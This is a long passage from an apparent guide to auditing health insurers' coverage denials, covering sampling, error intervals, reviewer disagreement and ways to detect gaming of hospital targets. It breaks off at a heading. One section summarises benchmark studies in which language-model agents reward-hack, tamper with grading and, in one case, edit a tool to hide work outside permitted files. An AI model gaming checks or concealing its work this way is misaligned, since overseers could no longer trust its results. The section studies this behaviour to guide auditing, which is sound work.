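Chart review can show whether a request met the criteria, but not how the refusal affected the patient. If a patient goes home because her insurer refused to cover a nursing home stay, an auditor can find out how she did at home, but no record will show how she would have recovered in the nursing home.

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the observed outcomes learns how likely an event is among people for whom a human already expected it, which is not what its developers meant it to learn.

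Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that this can turn a useful model into a misleading one. They trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs) which emergency patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. The training data came only from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization, an invasive test of the heart's arteries.

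The researchers measured how often each model gave a higher score to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Among catheterized patients, the models did so 74–77% of the time. Among untested patients, when predicting serious heart events in the next 30 days, they did so only 38–48% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

Some forms of heart disease barely show on an ECG. Doctors send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for the invasive test only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model may learn to treat it as a danger sign. The scores for tested and untested patients are not strictly comparable, because nobody had examined the untested patients' arteries, so the researchers had to use a different outcome for them. But this difference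 alone wouldn't obviously explain scores below 50%, and models trained on types of heart attack that do show on an ECG still scored 68–71% among untested patients.

A tool trained on appealed denials could fail in the same way. It would learn which appealed denials were wrong, but it might rank unappealed ones badly.

The 2018 paper suggests one partial remedy: where human experts consistently make the same decision, a model can use that decision as the label. This is risky in an audit of denials, because an insurer could consistently make the wrong decision, for example by always refusing care to patients with dementia who recover slowly.

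*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose an insurer assigns requests in rotation, and two reviewers each get 10,000 similar ones. The strict reviewer refuses 2,000 and the lenient one 1,000. If 1,500 of the strict reviewer's patients return to hospital, compared with 1,400 of the lenient reviewer's, then the extra 1,000 refusals led to about 100 extra returns. Even with 20,000 requests, this difference is barely distinguishable from chance. The comparison also can't show how refusal affects patients whom both reviewers would have refused.

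A single estimate of the harm, rather than a range, needs stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains single estimates by assuming that the recorded data captures everything that links the decision to the outcome, and that every kind of patient had some chance of either decision. The first assumption can fail if a reviewer spoke to the patient's doctor and learned things that aren't in the data, and the second fails if an insurer always refuses a service. In either case, an auditor can usually give only a range for the harm. I think most audits should make the wrong-denial rate their main result, because it doesn't depend on these assumptions.

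### Drawing the sample

Suppose an insurer approved 9,000 requests last month and denied 1,000, and the auditor can pay clinicians to read 400 files. A simple random sample, in which every file has the same chance of selection, would contain only about 40 denials. If clinicians found five of those wrong, the true error rate among denials could plausibly be between 6% and 26%.

Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the files into groups and sampling each separately. Here the auditor draws 200 denials and 200 approvals at random, and the clinicians judge 26 denials and 2 approvals to be wrong.

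| | Denials | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Files read | 200 | 200 |
| Found wrong | 26 | 2 |
| Error rate | 13% | 1% |
| 95% interval | 9.0–18.4% | 0.3–3.6% |
| Estimated wrong decisions | 130 | 90 |

Each denial in the sample represents 5 decisions and each approval represents 45, so the 26 wrong denials and 2 wrong approvals correspond to 26 × 5 + 2 × 45 = 220 wrong decisions out of 10,000, or 2.2%. The unweighted rate of 28 out of 400, or 7%, is misleading because denials make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the decisions.

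Even the correct total combines wrong denials, which can hurt patients, with wrong approvals, which mostly cost money, so the report should show them separately. The choice of denominator also affects how common wrong denials appear. The same 130 wrong denials are 13% of denials, 1.3% of all decisions and 1.4% of the 9,040 requests that met the criteria.

The intervals in the table use a formula named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. If clinicians read *n* files and find a share *p* wrong, the 95% interval is:

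**(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96**

If the auditor repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when errors are rare. For the approvals it gives −0.4% to 2.4%, and a rate can't be negative. If the clinicians had found no errors in the 200 files, it would give 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that all 9,000 approvals were right. Wilson's formula would give 0% to 1.9%.

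The auditor can also use the intervals to decide which cases to read next. The two errors found among the approvals are compatible with about 25 to 320 wrong approvals in total, so the approvals account for most of the uncertainty in the 2.2% overall error rate. Reading more approvals would narrow the interval for that rate, but an auditor who mainly cares about wrong denials should read more denials.

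Risk-targeted sampling means choosing the files that seem most likely to contain errors, such as refusals signed within seconds. It finds more wrong decisions per hour of reading than random sampling and suits an auditor who suspects a particular fault. But a 40% error rate among the targeted refusals doesn't mean that 40% of all refusals were wrong. The auditor can still estimate an overall rate if every file had a known chance of selection. For example, if the auditor reads half of the suspicious refusals and one in twenty of the rest, each error counts as two in the first group and twenty in the second.

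The auditor, not the company, should choose the files. The auditor should draw the sample after the period under review has ended, so that the company's reviewers can't take extra care over cases they know someone will check.

### What the inspector general found in 2022

The HHS Office of Inspector General applied these methods to Medicare Advantage in its 2022 review, which it now plans to follow up. It obtained lists of all denials that 15 large insurers issued from 1 to 7 June 2019. These insurers covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members. From the lists, investigators drew 250 denials of prior authorization and 250 denials of payment for care already given.

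Of the 500 cases, 70 had to be discarded, nearly all of them payment cases. Some were duplicates, and others were bookkeeping entries for which nobody had expected payment. For prior authorization, 247 cases remained. An auditor should therefore draw more cases than the analysis needs and check that each "denial" really is one.

| Insurers, by number of denials | Eligible denials that week | Cases reviewed | Denials each case stands for |
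|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest | 5,177 | 50 | 104 |
| Four medium-sized | 4,582 | 77 | 60 |
| Nine smallest | 2,514 | 120 | 21 |

The investigators took a smaller share of cases from the largest insurers to avoid burdening them with requests for files, which made the estimate less precise. After weighting, an estimated 13.3% of the prior authorization denials met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. A simple random sample of 247 cases with the same result would have given an interval of about 9.6% to 18.1%. For payment denials, the estimate was 18.1%, with an interval of 11.7% to 26.8%.

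The 13.3% amounts to about 1,600 wrong denials in one week. Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these within three months, mostly after appeals, so an auditor who reviewed only reversed denials would have missed most of the wrong ones.

The result is also a reason not to assume that all denials resemble the appealed ones. Plans had reversed 75% of appealed denials in the inspector general's 2018 study, but the chart review's figure of 13.3% suggests that a far smaller share of all denials were wrong. Differences in the years and kinds of denial covered can hardly explain such a large gap. The 13.3% covers all kinds of services in one week of 2019, so it may not hold for nursing home requests or for the software insurers use now.

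The review process probably made the estimate of wrong denials somewhat too low. Experts in medical coding first compared each case with the coverage rules, and physicians read the cases that depended on medical necessity. If a physician thought the care was necessary, a panel of three had to discuss the case and agree before the denial counted as wrong. If the physician thought the care was unnecessary, that one opinion was usually enough to uphold the denial. The panel's review could therefore remove wrong denials from the count but could rarely add any.

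The review was not blind either. The coding experts saw the insurer's reason for each denial, which may have influenced them in the insurer's favour. Hiding the reason would not have been enough, because a reviewer who reads only denials knows the decision in every case. Auditors can hide the decision by mixing in approvals and removing decision letters and later correspondence from the files.

The inspector general published the size of each group and described every denial found wrong, so outsiders can check the arithmetic and dispute individual judgments. This is a good model for other audits. CMS's yearly audits examined a sample of denials from each selected insurer but did not calculate a rate of inappropriate denials. The inspector general recommended that CMS consider targeting services with a history of wrong denials. Targeting would probably find more of them, but CMS would still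 need a random sample to learn whether the problem was getting better or worse.

### When reviewers disagree

Two careful doctors can read the same file and disagree about whether the patient needs daily therapy. An audit should have at least two clinicians read a good share of the files separately before discussing them, because discussion hides how much they initially disagreed.

The percentage of files on which two reviewers agree can overstate their reliability, because some agreement happens by chance. Two reviewers who each called 13% of denials wrong at random would still agree on about 77% of files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the reviewers agreed on 90% of files, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.774) ÷ (1 − 0.774), or about 0.56, which is only moderate agreement.

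Suppose both reviewers call 20 of the 200 sampled denials wrong and they disagree about another 12. The auditor can ask a third clinician to decide the 12, but should also report that the rate of wrong denials is 10% if both reviewers must agree and 16% if one reviewer's opinion is enough. If the disagreements cluster on one phrase in the criteria, the phrase is probably too vague for anyone, including the insurer's staff, to apply consistently.

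Reviewers' mistakes distort the estimated error rate most when true errors are rare. If 1% of approvals are wrong and reviewers catch them all, but also wrongly flag 2% of the correct ones, they will report an error rate of about 3%. In the example above, they would estimate nearly 270 wrong approvals when there were only 90. Wilson's interval doesn't account for this because it covers only random sampling error. A second reviewer should therefore check every approval flagged as an error and some of those the first reviewer judged correct.

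### Letting a language model read first

A language model can search a long record faster than a clinician, so an auditor may want to use one to pre-screen the files. This is reasonable if the model only sorts the files and clinicians also read a random sample of those it clears.

Suppose a model reviews all 1,000 denials, flags 200 as doubtful and clears 800. Clinicians then read 100 from each group and find 50 wrong in the flagged group and 4 in the cleared group. That gives an estimate of 100 wrong denials in the flagged group and 32 in the cleared group, or 13.2% of all denials. The margin of error is about a fifth smaller than it would be with 200 files chosen at random, so using the model made the audit more precise even though the model missed some errors. An auditor who skipped the cleared group would have missed about a quarter of the wrong denials.

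The clinicians shouldn't know which pile a file came from, since that would reveal how the model classified it. The auditor should also use a different model from the insurer's. If the insurer's software misses handwritten therapy notes, an identical model would miss them too and clear the files that most need reading. For the same reason, clinicians should work from the original record rather than the model's summary.

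### Who should carry out the audit?

Internal auditors have the most access to a system. Raji and colleagues point out that outsiders can usually see only its outputs, because companies protect their models and training data as trade secrets. An internal team can interview staff, read unpublished documents and stop a product before it harms anyone. But the team works for the company and reports mainly to people inside it, who may prefer not to count wrong denials.

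Even an internal team may not see everything if the company bought its software. Davis and colleagues describe an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca where the auditors could examine less because the company depended on outside suppliers for data and models. An insurer that delegates reviews to a contractor could have the same problem unless its contract gives it access to the contractor's logs.

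A company can also pay an outside firm to review it. UnitedHealth Group released two such reviews in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Flags Compliance Gaps in Outside Consultant Reviews* (2025) reported that they called the company's policies "robust" but noted continuing problems. One, by FTI Consulting, covered how UnitedHealthcare manages care services and drew on 62 earlier audits by outside regulators and similar bodies. UnitedHealth Group's *Care Services Management Report and Context* summarises the findings favourably, reporting that the Medicaid and commercial plans fully met accreditation benchmarks and that decisions were "clinically grounded".

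Healthcare Dive reported that FTI found no documented corrective action after 9 of the 62 audits, and thought the company's quality work seemed focused on keeping its accreditation instead of improving its reviews. UnitedHealth promised to track audit findings with due dates. The consultants were clearly willing to criticise their client, but the client chose the question, and a review of policies and past audits can't establish how many patients were wrongly refused care. In November 2026, UnitedHealth Group released another independent review, of how it develops and maintains its medical policies. That is useful for auditing the rule, but decisions made under a good policy can still be wrong.

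Independent auditors choose their own question, but they need legal power to get the files. The inspector general could require insurers to hand over complete case records. State regulators can also examine insurers. One examination by the Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance covered an insurer's management, grievance procedures and utilization review. Groups without such powers get much less. EFF sued to get WISeR status reports and complaints, which can reveal delays but aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

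Internal and outside audits work best together. An insurer's own team could review files every month, while an outsider draws the sample and rereads some of the files, including ones the team judged correct. Raji and colleagues see internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny, partly because they produce documents that outsiders can later check.

### Ten records a year

WISeR shows how little a very small sample can establish. Since the summer of 2026, its vendors have exempted some doctors and suppliers from review. Under CMS's guide, a doctor can qualify with as few as 10 requests in an assessment period, if at least 90% are approved. Vendors may lower the required approval rate but not raise it. Virtix Health sets it at 80% in Washington state (*WISeR Model*, 2026). In Texas, the vendor Cohere's system automatically approves exempt doctors' requests and claims, according to West's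 *WISeR to Roll Out Gold-Card Program for Texas Physicians July 6* (2026).

An exemption lasts at least a year. The vendor may request records for at most 10 of a doctor's claims a year to check whether the doctor still deserves the exemption. If a share *q* of the doctor's claims is improper and the vendor picks 10 at random, the chance of finding no improper claims is (1 − q)¹⁰.

| Share of claims that are improper | Chance that ten records show none |
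|---|---|
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 3% |

Ten clean records are good evidence against widespread abuse but weak evidence of good practice. With zero errors in ten records, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0% to 28%. The vendor would need to review 29 records to have a 95% chance of catching at least one improper claim from a doctor whose claims are improper 10% of the time. The check can also be unfair to careful doctors, since a doctor with only 2% improper claims has an 18% chance of having at least one among the ten.

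Qualifying on ten requests is just as uncertain. A doctor whose requests deserve approval 80% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten approved, assuming the vendor decides each one correctly. If the vendor wrongly refuses many requests, good doctors will miss the threshold.

Vendors also receive exempt doctors' claims every month and may use "other reasonable means" of checking, as long as they disclose them. A vendor could look for sudden jumps in volume in these claims and request those records first, which would probably catch more abuse than a random draw. CMS presumably set the limit because exemptions are meant to spare good doctors paperwork, and asking each of them for 29 records would defeat much of that purpose.

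The limit matters less for judging the programme as a whole. If 300 exempt doctors each supplied ten randomly chosen records, CMS would have 3,000. That would be enough to estimate the overall share of improper claims to within about one percentage point if the doctors bill similar numbers of claims. If they don't, CMS would have to weight each doctor's result by claim volume, and the estimate would be less precise. The records would cover only care that patients received, so CMS couldn't use them to find wrong denials.

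## How can an auditor tell gaming from ordinary error?

A chart review can show how many decisions were wrong, but usually not why. Ordinary error scatters in both directions, while gaming shifts cases in the direction the measure rewards without advancing the real goal. An auditor has to test for both the shift and the lack of progress, because a hospital whose care improves also moves in the rewarded direction.

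Five checks help an auditor tell gaming from ordinary error, and the best evidence on how they work comes from two hospital targets. England's target is for emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours of arrival. In the United States, Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program cuts payments to hospitals where more patients than expected are readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

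### Compare the rewarded measure with an outcome that earns nothing

The auditor needs the rewarded measure and a second measure for the same patients over the same years. The second should come from a source the organisation doesn't control, such as death records. If the rewarded measure improves while the second stays flat or gets worse, the improvement may not be real.

The four-hour target did well on this check in its early years. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied all 155 English hospital trusts and found that waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the side effects critics had predicted. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the policy shortened affected patients' visits by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%, although doctors also admitted more patients and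 treated them more intensively. The target did not reward hospitals for survival, so falsified waiting times can't explain the fall in deaths.

To detect gaming, an auditor has to choose an outcome that the suspected gaming would harm. According to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, eye clinics in Bristol met a waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients were estimated to have lost their sight over two years. Neither death records nor waiting times for new patients would have revealed this harm.

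The second outcome may also be changing for other reasons. Critics of the readmission penalty feared that hospitals would turn away patients who needed to come back, and some studies have linked the programme to more deaths. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* examined the years 2006 to 2014 and found that deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose for heart failure and pneumonia. But they had been rising before Medicare announced the programme, and the trend did not change at the announcement or when the penalties began. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the penalty appear to cause a rise that was already under way.

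Current English figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that hospitals last met the 95% standard in 2013–14. Performance fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and recovered to 74.9% in 2025–26. Yet *Investment in EDs has not cut lengthy waiting times as promised* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the share of patients waiting 12 hours or more has tripled since Covid.

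Gaming could produce this pattern, because a hospital can't improve its result on the target by hurrying a patient who has already waited five hours. Full wards could also produce it, and the auditors blamed much of it on the slow flow of patients through hospitals. An auditor could distinguish the two by checking whether staff take a patient who has waited three hours and fifty minutes ahead of a sicker one who has waited four hours and ten minutes.

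### Look for cases bunched at a threshold

An auditor needs the exact time or score for each case, because the share of patients who met a deadline can't show whether cases bunch just before it. Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* cites official figures for 2007–08 showing that English trusts typically dealt with 6% of patients in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. In nine trusts the share was 9% or more.

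Bunching proves that staff responded to the deadline, but they may have done so by working faster. Gruber and colleagues used bunching to measure the same policy's effects and found that patients benefited. Deaths are stronger evidence of gaming because staff can't choose when a patient dies. CHKS (2016), a commercial analyst of hospital data, found more than 300 emergency department deaths recorded in the 239th minute and fewer than 25 in the 241st. The recorded minute may be when the body left the department, but even then the target changed the timing without helping the patient.

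New Zealand adopted a six-hour version of the target in 2009. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four hospitals there from 2007 to 2012 and developed two measures of bunching that an auditor could reuse.

The first measure is the share of patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes whose stay was exactly 360 minutes, the last minute that meets the target. This share should be about 10%, but at one hospital it reached 24% in 2011. The second measure is the percentage of admitted patients who left in the 15 minutes up to the deadline, minus the average for the 15-minute periods on either side. If 9% left in the 15 minutes up to the deadline, 4% in the period before and 2% in the period after, the spike would be 9 − (4 + 2)/2 = 6 percentage points. By 2012 the spike was around 4 points at three of the hospitals and over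 8 at the fourth.

A genuine rush to meet the deadline would raise both numbers. If departures per minute halved after the deadline because staff had already moved people on, departures at 360 minutes would make up 18% of their group instead of 10%. Interviews gave better evidence of false records. The researchers did not ask about gaming, but staff at all four hospitals volunteered that colleagues had recorded patients as gone when the patients were still in the department.

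The same check works for the nursing home forecasts described earlier. An auditor could plot the number of days between each patient's forecast discharge date and the day coverage ended. A sharp peak at zero would suggest that reviewers were ending coverage to match the forecast, since patients' recovery times vary more than that.

### Look for cases moved into a category that nobody counts

Sometimes a patient's label changes but the patient stays in the same place. To detect this, the auditor needs counts for every category, including those the measure ignores, and should check whether an ignored category grows as the counted one shrinks.

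By 2012, one of the New Zealand hospitals recorded 24% of its emergency patients as staying under 15 minutes, mostly because it sent people referred by their family doctors straight to a short-stay unit. That is a legitimate way to treat them, but emergency staff never cared for them. Counting them as emergency visits added thousands of short stays that counted as successes to the hospital's total.

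A waiting-time measure can also miss patients because of when it starts the clock. England's official count of 12-hour waits timed each wait from when a doctor decided to admit the patient. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2022) found that in 2020–21, there were 21 times as many stays of 12 hours or more from arrival as there were delays in the official count. The official definition caused this gap, so it isn't evidence that any hospital cheated.

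The readmission penalty produced the longest dispute over relabelling. A hospital can keep a patient under observation instead of formally admitting her, often on the same ward with the same staff. Medicare's readmission measure ignores observation stays, whether they are the first visit or the return. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, recalculated the results from 8.9 million hospital stays. The table shows the percentage-point change in the 30-day readmission rate from the period before the programme to the period after penalties began. The targeted conditions were heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia.

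| What counts as a hospital stay | Targeted conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal admissions only | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Observation stays too | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 (not significant) |

Under the official definition, readmissions fell and the penalty seems to have helped. If observation stays are also counted, more than half of the fall disappears, and so does the penalty's apparent effect. This could suggest that hospitals were hiding readmissions.

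A team with mostly the same members reached a different conclusion the next year. Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, reasoned that hospitals dodging the penalty would mainly relabel stays for the conditions it covered. As a share of hospital stays, observation stays rose by 1.80 percentage points for those conditions and by 1.67 points for the comparison group. In their statistical model, growth was faster for targeted conditions after penalties began, but only by 0.02 points a month.

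The finances are also evidence against deliberate evasion. Wright and colleagues note that relabelling an admission as an observation stay can cut the hospital's payment for it by more than 75%, while the average penalty in 2018 was $217,000 for the whole year. Hospitals had a better reason to use observation stays, because Medicare's payment auditors were looking for short admissions that should have been observation stays. The auditors identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in 2013, whereas readmission penalties came to $521 million in 2022.

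The two papers are compatible. Hospitals probably moved patients into observation to satisfy one set of auditors, which also made their readmission rates look better to another set. Some hospitals may still have gamed the penalty. Wright and colleagues cite a study in which hospitals that had escaped penalties used significantly more observation stays for heart failure patients just before the 30-day cut-off than just after it.

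Changes in record-keeping can mislead an auditor in the same way. During these years Medicare raised the number of diagnoses allowed on a claim from 9 to 25. Hospitals could then list more illnesses, so patients looked sicker on paper and readmission rates adjusted for illness went down. Sabbatini and colleagues report that several studies attribute half to two-thirds or more of the fall after the programme's announcement to this change.

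In an audit of denials, the categories to watch are dismissals, withdrawn requests and new requests that replace appeals.

### Compare sites before and after a staged rollout

If an organisation introduces a reward or a tool at different sites on different dates, the later sites show what would have happened at the earlier ones without it. The auditor needs data from before the first start date, the exact start date for each site, and a measure whose definition stayed the same throughout.

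Suppose an insurer switches on a review tool in its northern offices in January and its southern offices in July. By June, the northern refusal rate has risen from 10% to 16% and the southern rate from 10% to 12%. The south's 2-point rise reflects whatever changed everywhere, so the tool accounts for the other 4 points in the north. Clinicians then read random samples of approvals and refusals from both regions, from before and after January. If the north's extra refusals mostly failed the coverage criteria, the tool found real waste. If wrong refusals and wrong approvals both rose, the tool is simply inaccurate. If only wrong refusals rose, the errors shifted in the direction that saves the insurer money, and the auditor should look for the cause in targets and contracts.

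UnitedHealthcare's rising denial rates, described earlier, can't be analysed this way because too much changed at once.

New Zealand's target began nationwide in 2009, but differences in timing make the four hospitals resemble a staged rollout. One hospital had set its own six-hour target in 2008, and suspicious 360-minute records appeared there earlier than at the others. Two others opened bigger departments with more short-stay beds in early 2011, and gaming increased at both afterwards, when managers had somewhere new to put patients who were about to miss the deadline.

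Tenbensel and colleagues also report that the real benefits to patients came in the first 18 months, before gaming intensified. A study would therefore have found mostly benefits if it stopped after a year, and mostly gaming if it began in 2011. This may partly explain why Kelman and Friedman, whose data end in 2006, found no harm in England.

Medicare phased in its penalty by disease and announced in 2013 that it would add chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition. Observation stays then grew from 8.4% to 11.9% of hospital stays for COPD, and from 5.3% to 6.6% for other conditions. The larger rise for COPD looks like relabelling, but the difference in monthly growth was not statistically significant. Wright and colleagues count this as further evidence against gaming, but the result is closer to inconclusive. Their confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.03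 to 0.10 percentage points a month, and a difference at the top of that range would add more than two points over two years.

Staged comparisons can also fail if managers start with their best or worst offices, or if staff who know a reward is coming change their behaviour before it arrives.

### Compare organisations that face different rewards

When a reward applies to only some organisations, an auditor can use the exempt ones as a comparison. The auditor needs their contracts as well as their results, plus enough detail about patients to compare similar cases.

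Sabbatini and colleagues used hospitals exempt from the readmission penalty as a comparison group. Readmissions fell by about half a percentage point more at the exempt hospitals, whether or not observation stays were counted. The penalty may not have caused the smaller decline at the hospitals it covered, because the exempt group consisted of small rural hospitals, federal hospitals and all hospitals in Maryland, which may have differed from the rest in many other ways.

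It can be safer to compare an organisation's behaviour before and after its reward changes. Auditors will be able to do this when Medicare removes the appeals measures from its star ratings.

### Ranking organisations by how much they game

In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) turned the comparison of organisations into a formal method. Their main example is "upcoding", in which a health insurer reports false diagnoses because the government pays more for sicker members. They cite an estimate that upcoding costs US taxpayers over $12 billion a year.

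In their model, each insurer chooses the share of members it will report as having a disease. Reporting more brings in more money but also carries a cost, such as inventing evidence or risking a penalty, and the cost grows with the distance from the truth. Each insurer has a deterrence parameter, λ, which says how heavily that cost weighs on it. An insurer with a low λ games more readily. It chooses the reported rate *d* that maximises:

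**payout(*d*) − λ × cost(*d* − true rate)**

In the paper's example, the payout is *d* and the cost is λ times the square of the exaggeration. The best choice of *d* is then the true rate plus 1/(2λ).

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of disease | 5% | 12% |
| Deterrence, λ | 10 | 30 |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lowest λ that fits the reported rate | 5 | 3.66 |
| Rate it would report for Plan 1's members | 10% | 6.7% |

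An auditor sees only the reported rate. Plan 1's 10% could be entirely honest, entirely invented or anything in between, and each possibility implies a different λ. The data therefore give a minimum for λ but no maximum. An auditor can't determine the amount of gaming without already knowing the true rate, and would have little need for the method if that rate were known.

Plan 1 exaggerates disease by 5 points and Plan 2 by only 1.7, but ranking the plans by that minimum makes Plan 2 look like the worse offender because its minimum is lower. Plan 2 reports more disease mainly because its members are sicker.

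The last row of the table avoids this problem by comparing what each plan would report for the same members. Their true rate is then the same for both plans, so it can't affect the order. Chang and colleagues prove that the plan with the higher reported rate must have the lower λ. Nobody can observe Plan 2 reporting on Plan 1's members, so the method estimates this from how Plan 2 reports on similar members of its own. It repeats the comparison for every pair of plans and then ranks them.

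The proof depends on some strong assumptions:

- All plans face the same payment formula and the same basic costs of exaggerating, apart from λ. Payouts rise steadily or level off, while the cost of each further exaggeration grows.
- Plans only ever exaggerate upwards, and gaming explains any difference that remains between them. A plan that is simply better at finding undiagnosed diabetes would look like a cheat.
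- The data truthfully record everything that affects both which plan a person joins and whether the plan reports the disease.
- Every kind of member has some chance of being in any plan.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial data that met these assumptions, with 20 organisations and 500 cases each. When members differed a lot between organisations, auditing the top seven on the list caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a standard method that looks for unusual records. When members were alike across organisations, this advantage disappeared. When the least honest organisations had the healthiest members, picking those with the highest reported rates did worse than picking at random.

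To test the method on real health insurance data, Chang and colleagues used records of 37,893 people in traditional Medicare. Because insurers' claims are not widely available, they treated each US state as one organisation and ranked the states by how readily doctors there diagnosed diabetes. They then compared the ranking with 104 facts about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved a larger presence of for-profit providers, which fits the suspicion that profit encourages upcoding. But the strongest was only 0.29, and the other four were not statistically significant. Even if all 104 facts were unrelated to the ranking, chance alone would produce about five significant correlations. The model also adjusted for earlier diagnoses, which the same providers may have inflated. These results are too weak to show that the method detects gaming in practice.

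An auditor could adapt the method to denials by comparing how often insurers refuse the same requests. WISeR's vendors share a payment formula, which fits the first assumption well. However, each is the only vendor in its state, so a difference between vendors could come from local medical practice, and doctors who face a strict vendor may stop sending weak requests. Even a correct ranking would not show how much any vendor is gaming, since all of them could be gaming heavily or hardly at all.

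### Do AI agents exploit the checks they face?

In these examples, people decided how to respond to a target. As insurers hand more of the work to language-model agents, the agents themselves may learn to satisfy a check without doing the job, as agents did in the cheating tests described earlier.

How often this happens depends heavily on the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. Prompts about valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models longer tasks with opportunities to skip a verification step or tamper with the grading, and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. In 72% of the episodes with an exploit, the model's written reasoning explicitly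 justified it, often as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) found far less exploitation. Its long engineering tasks had no planted bait, and only 38 of 2,912 attempts (1.3%) involved an exploit, though the rate for one of the fourteen models was 5.3%. Tampering with the grader never raised a score. To hide work outside the permitted files, one model edited the tool that collected its changes, but the grader used its own clean copy, so the edit had no effect. Thaman also found that simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut the exploit rate by 87.7% without reducing task success.

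None of these studies tested utilization review, so they don't show that agents exploit checks there. But an agent graded on whether it cites a page of the record for every criterion could cite irrelevant pages, and one graded on speed could mark difficult requests as incomplete. Reading the agent's stated reasons would catch some of this, but in Thaman's tests the agents gave no reasons for more than a quarter of exploits. An auditor should therefore keep the answers and the grading software where the agent can't reach them, and compare the agent's scores with clinicians' blind readings of the same files.

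## Can rules that define avoidable outcomes be checked without reviewing every case?

An avoidability rule is a written rule that classifies an event, such as an emergency visit, as one the patient could have avoided or had treated elsewhere. Insurers use these rules to decide which visits to question, and health services use them to count the visits a clinic could have handled. Under a given rule, the same facts always produce the same classification, so an auditor can check much of the rule without reviewing every case.

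Reading a rule's text is enough to find contradictions, gaps and conditions that depend on facts nobody had at the time. Running the rule on past records shows which patients it would flag and what care they received. Clinicians have to read charts to judge whether the rule is right about those patients, but a sample of a few hundred charts can represent a very large number of visits.

### How the New York University algorithm rates a visit

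Many US researchers and policymakers use an algorithm from New York University (NYU) that rates emergency visits by discharge diagnosis, the diagnosis a doctor records when the patient leaves. *Concordance in Medical Urgency Classification of Discharge Diagnoses and Reasons for Visit* (Giannouchos, Ukert and Wright, 2024) explains that the algorithm first sets aside injuries, mental illness, and alcohol and drug problems, then gives each remaining diagnosis a probability of belonging to each of four categories. The categories are nonemergent visits, emergent visits treatable in primary care, visits that need emergency department care for an illness that earlier treatment could have prevented, and visits that need such care for an illness that earlier treatment could not have prevented. The table merges the last two.

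| Discharge diagnosis | Nonemergent | Emergent, treatable in primary care | Emergency department care needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic fluid in the middle ear | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Headache | 77.9% | 9.1% | 13.0% |
| Pain in the upper back (thoracic spine) | 0% | 33.4% | 66.6% |
| Heart attack | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The original probabilities came from a panel of emergency physicians and researchers who reviewed about 6,000 records. Later researchers extended the algorithm to more diagnoses but did not aim to make it more accurate.

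For 1,000 visits that end in a diagnosis of headache, the algorithm estimates that 779 were nonemergent, 91 were treatable in primary care and 130 needed the emergency department. It doesn't identify which 130. A health department doesn't need that information to estimate how many visits its clinics could absorb. But an insurer that refused to pay for any diagnosis rated at least 75% nonemergent would deny payment for all 1,000 visits, including the 130 that needed the emergency department.

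An emergency visit can be classed as avoidable even when the patient was right to come. One of the NYU categories covers emergencies that earlier care might have prevented, such as an asthma attack in someone whose treatment had lapsed. Adding this category to the nonemergent visits mixes failures of primary care with poor decisions by patients. Strum, Mondoux and colleagues (2024) report in *Validating the Emergency Department Avoidability Classification (EDAC)* that the avoidable share of emergency visits ranges from 5% to 90% across published definitions.

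### What an auditor can find in the text

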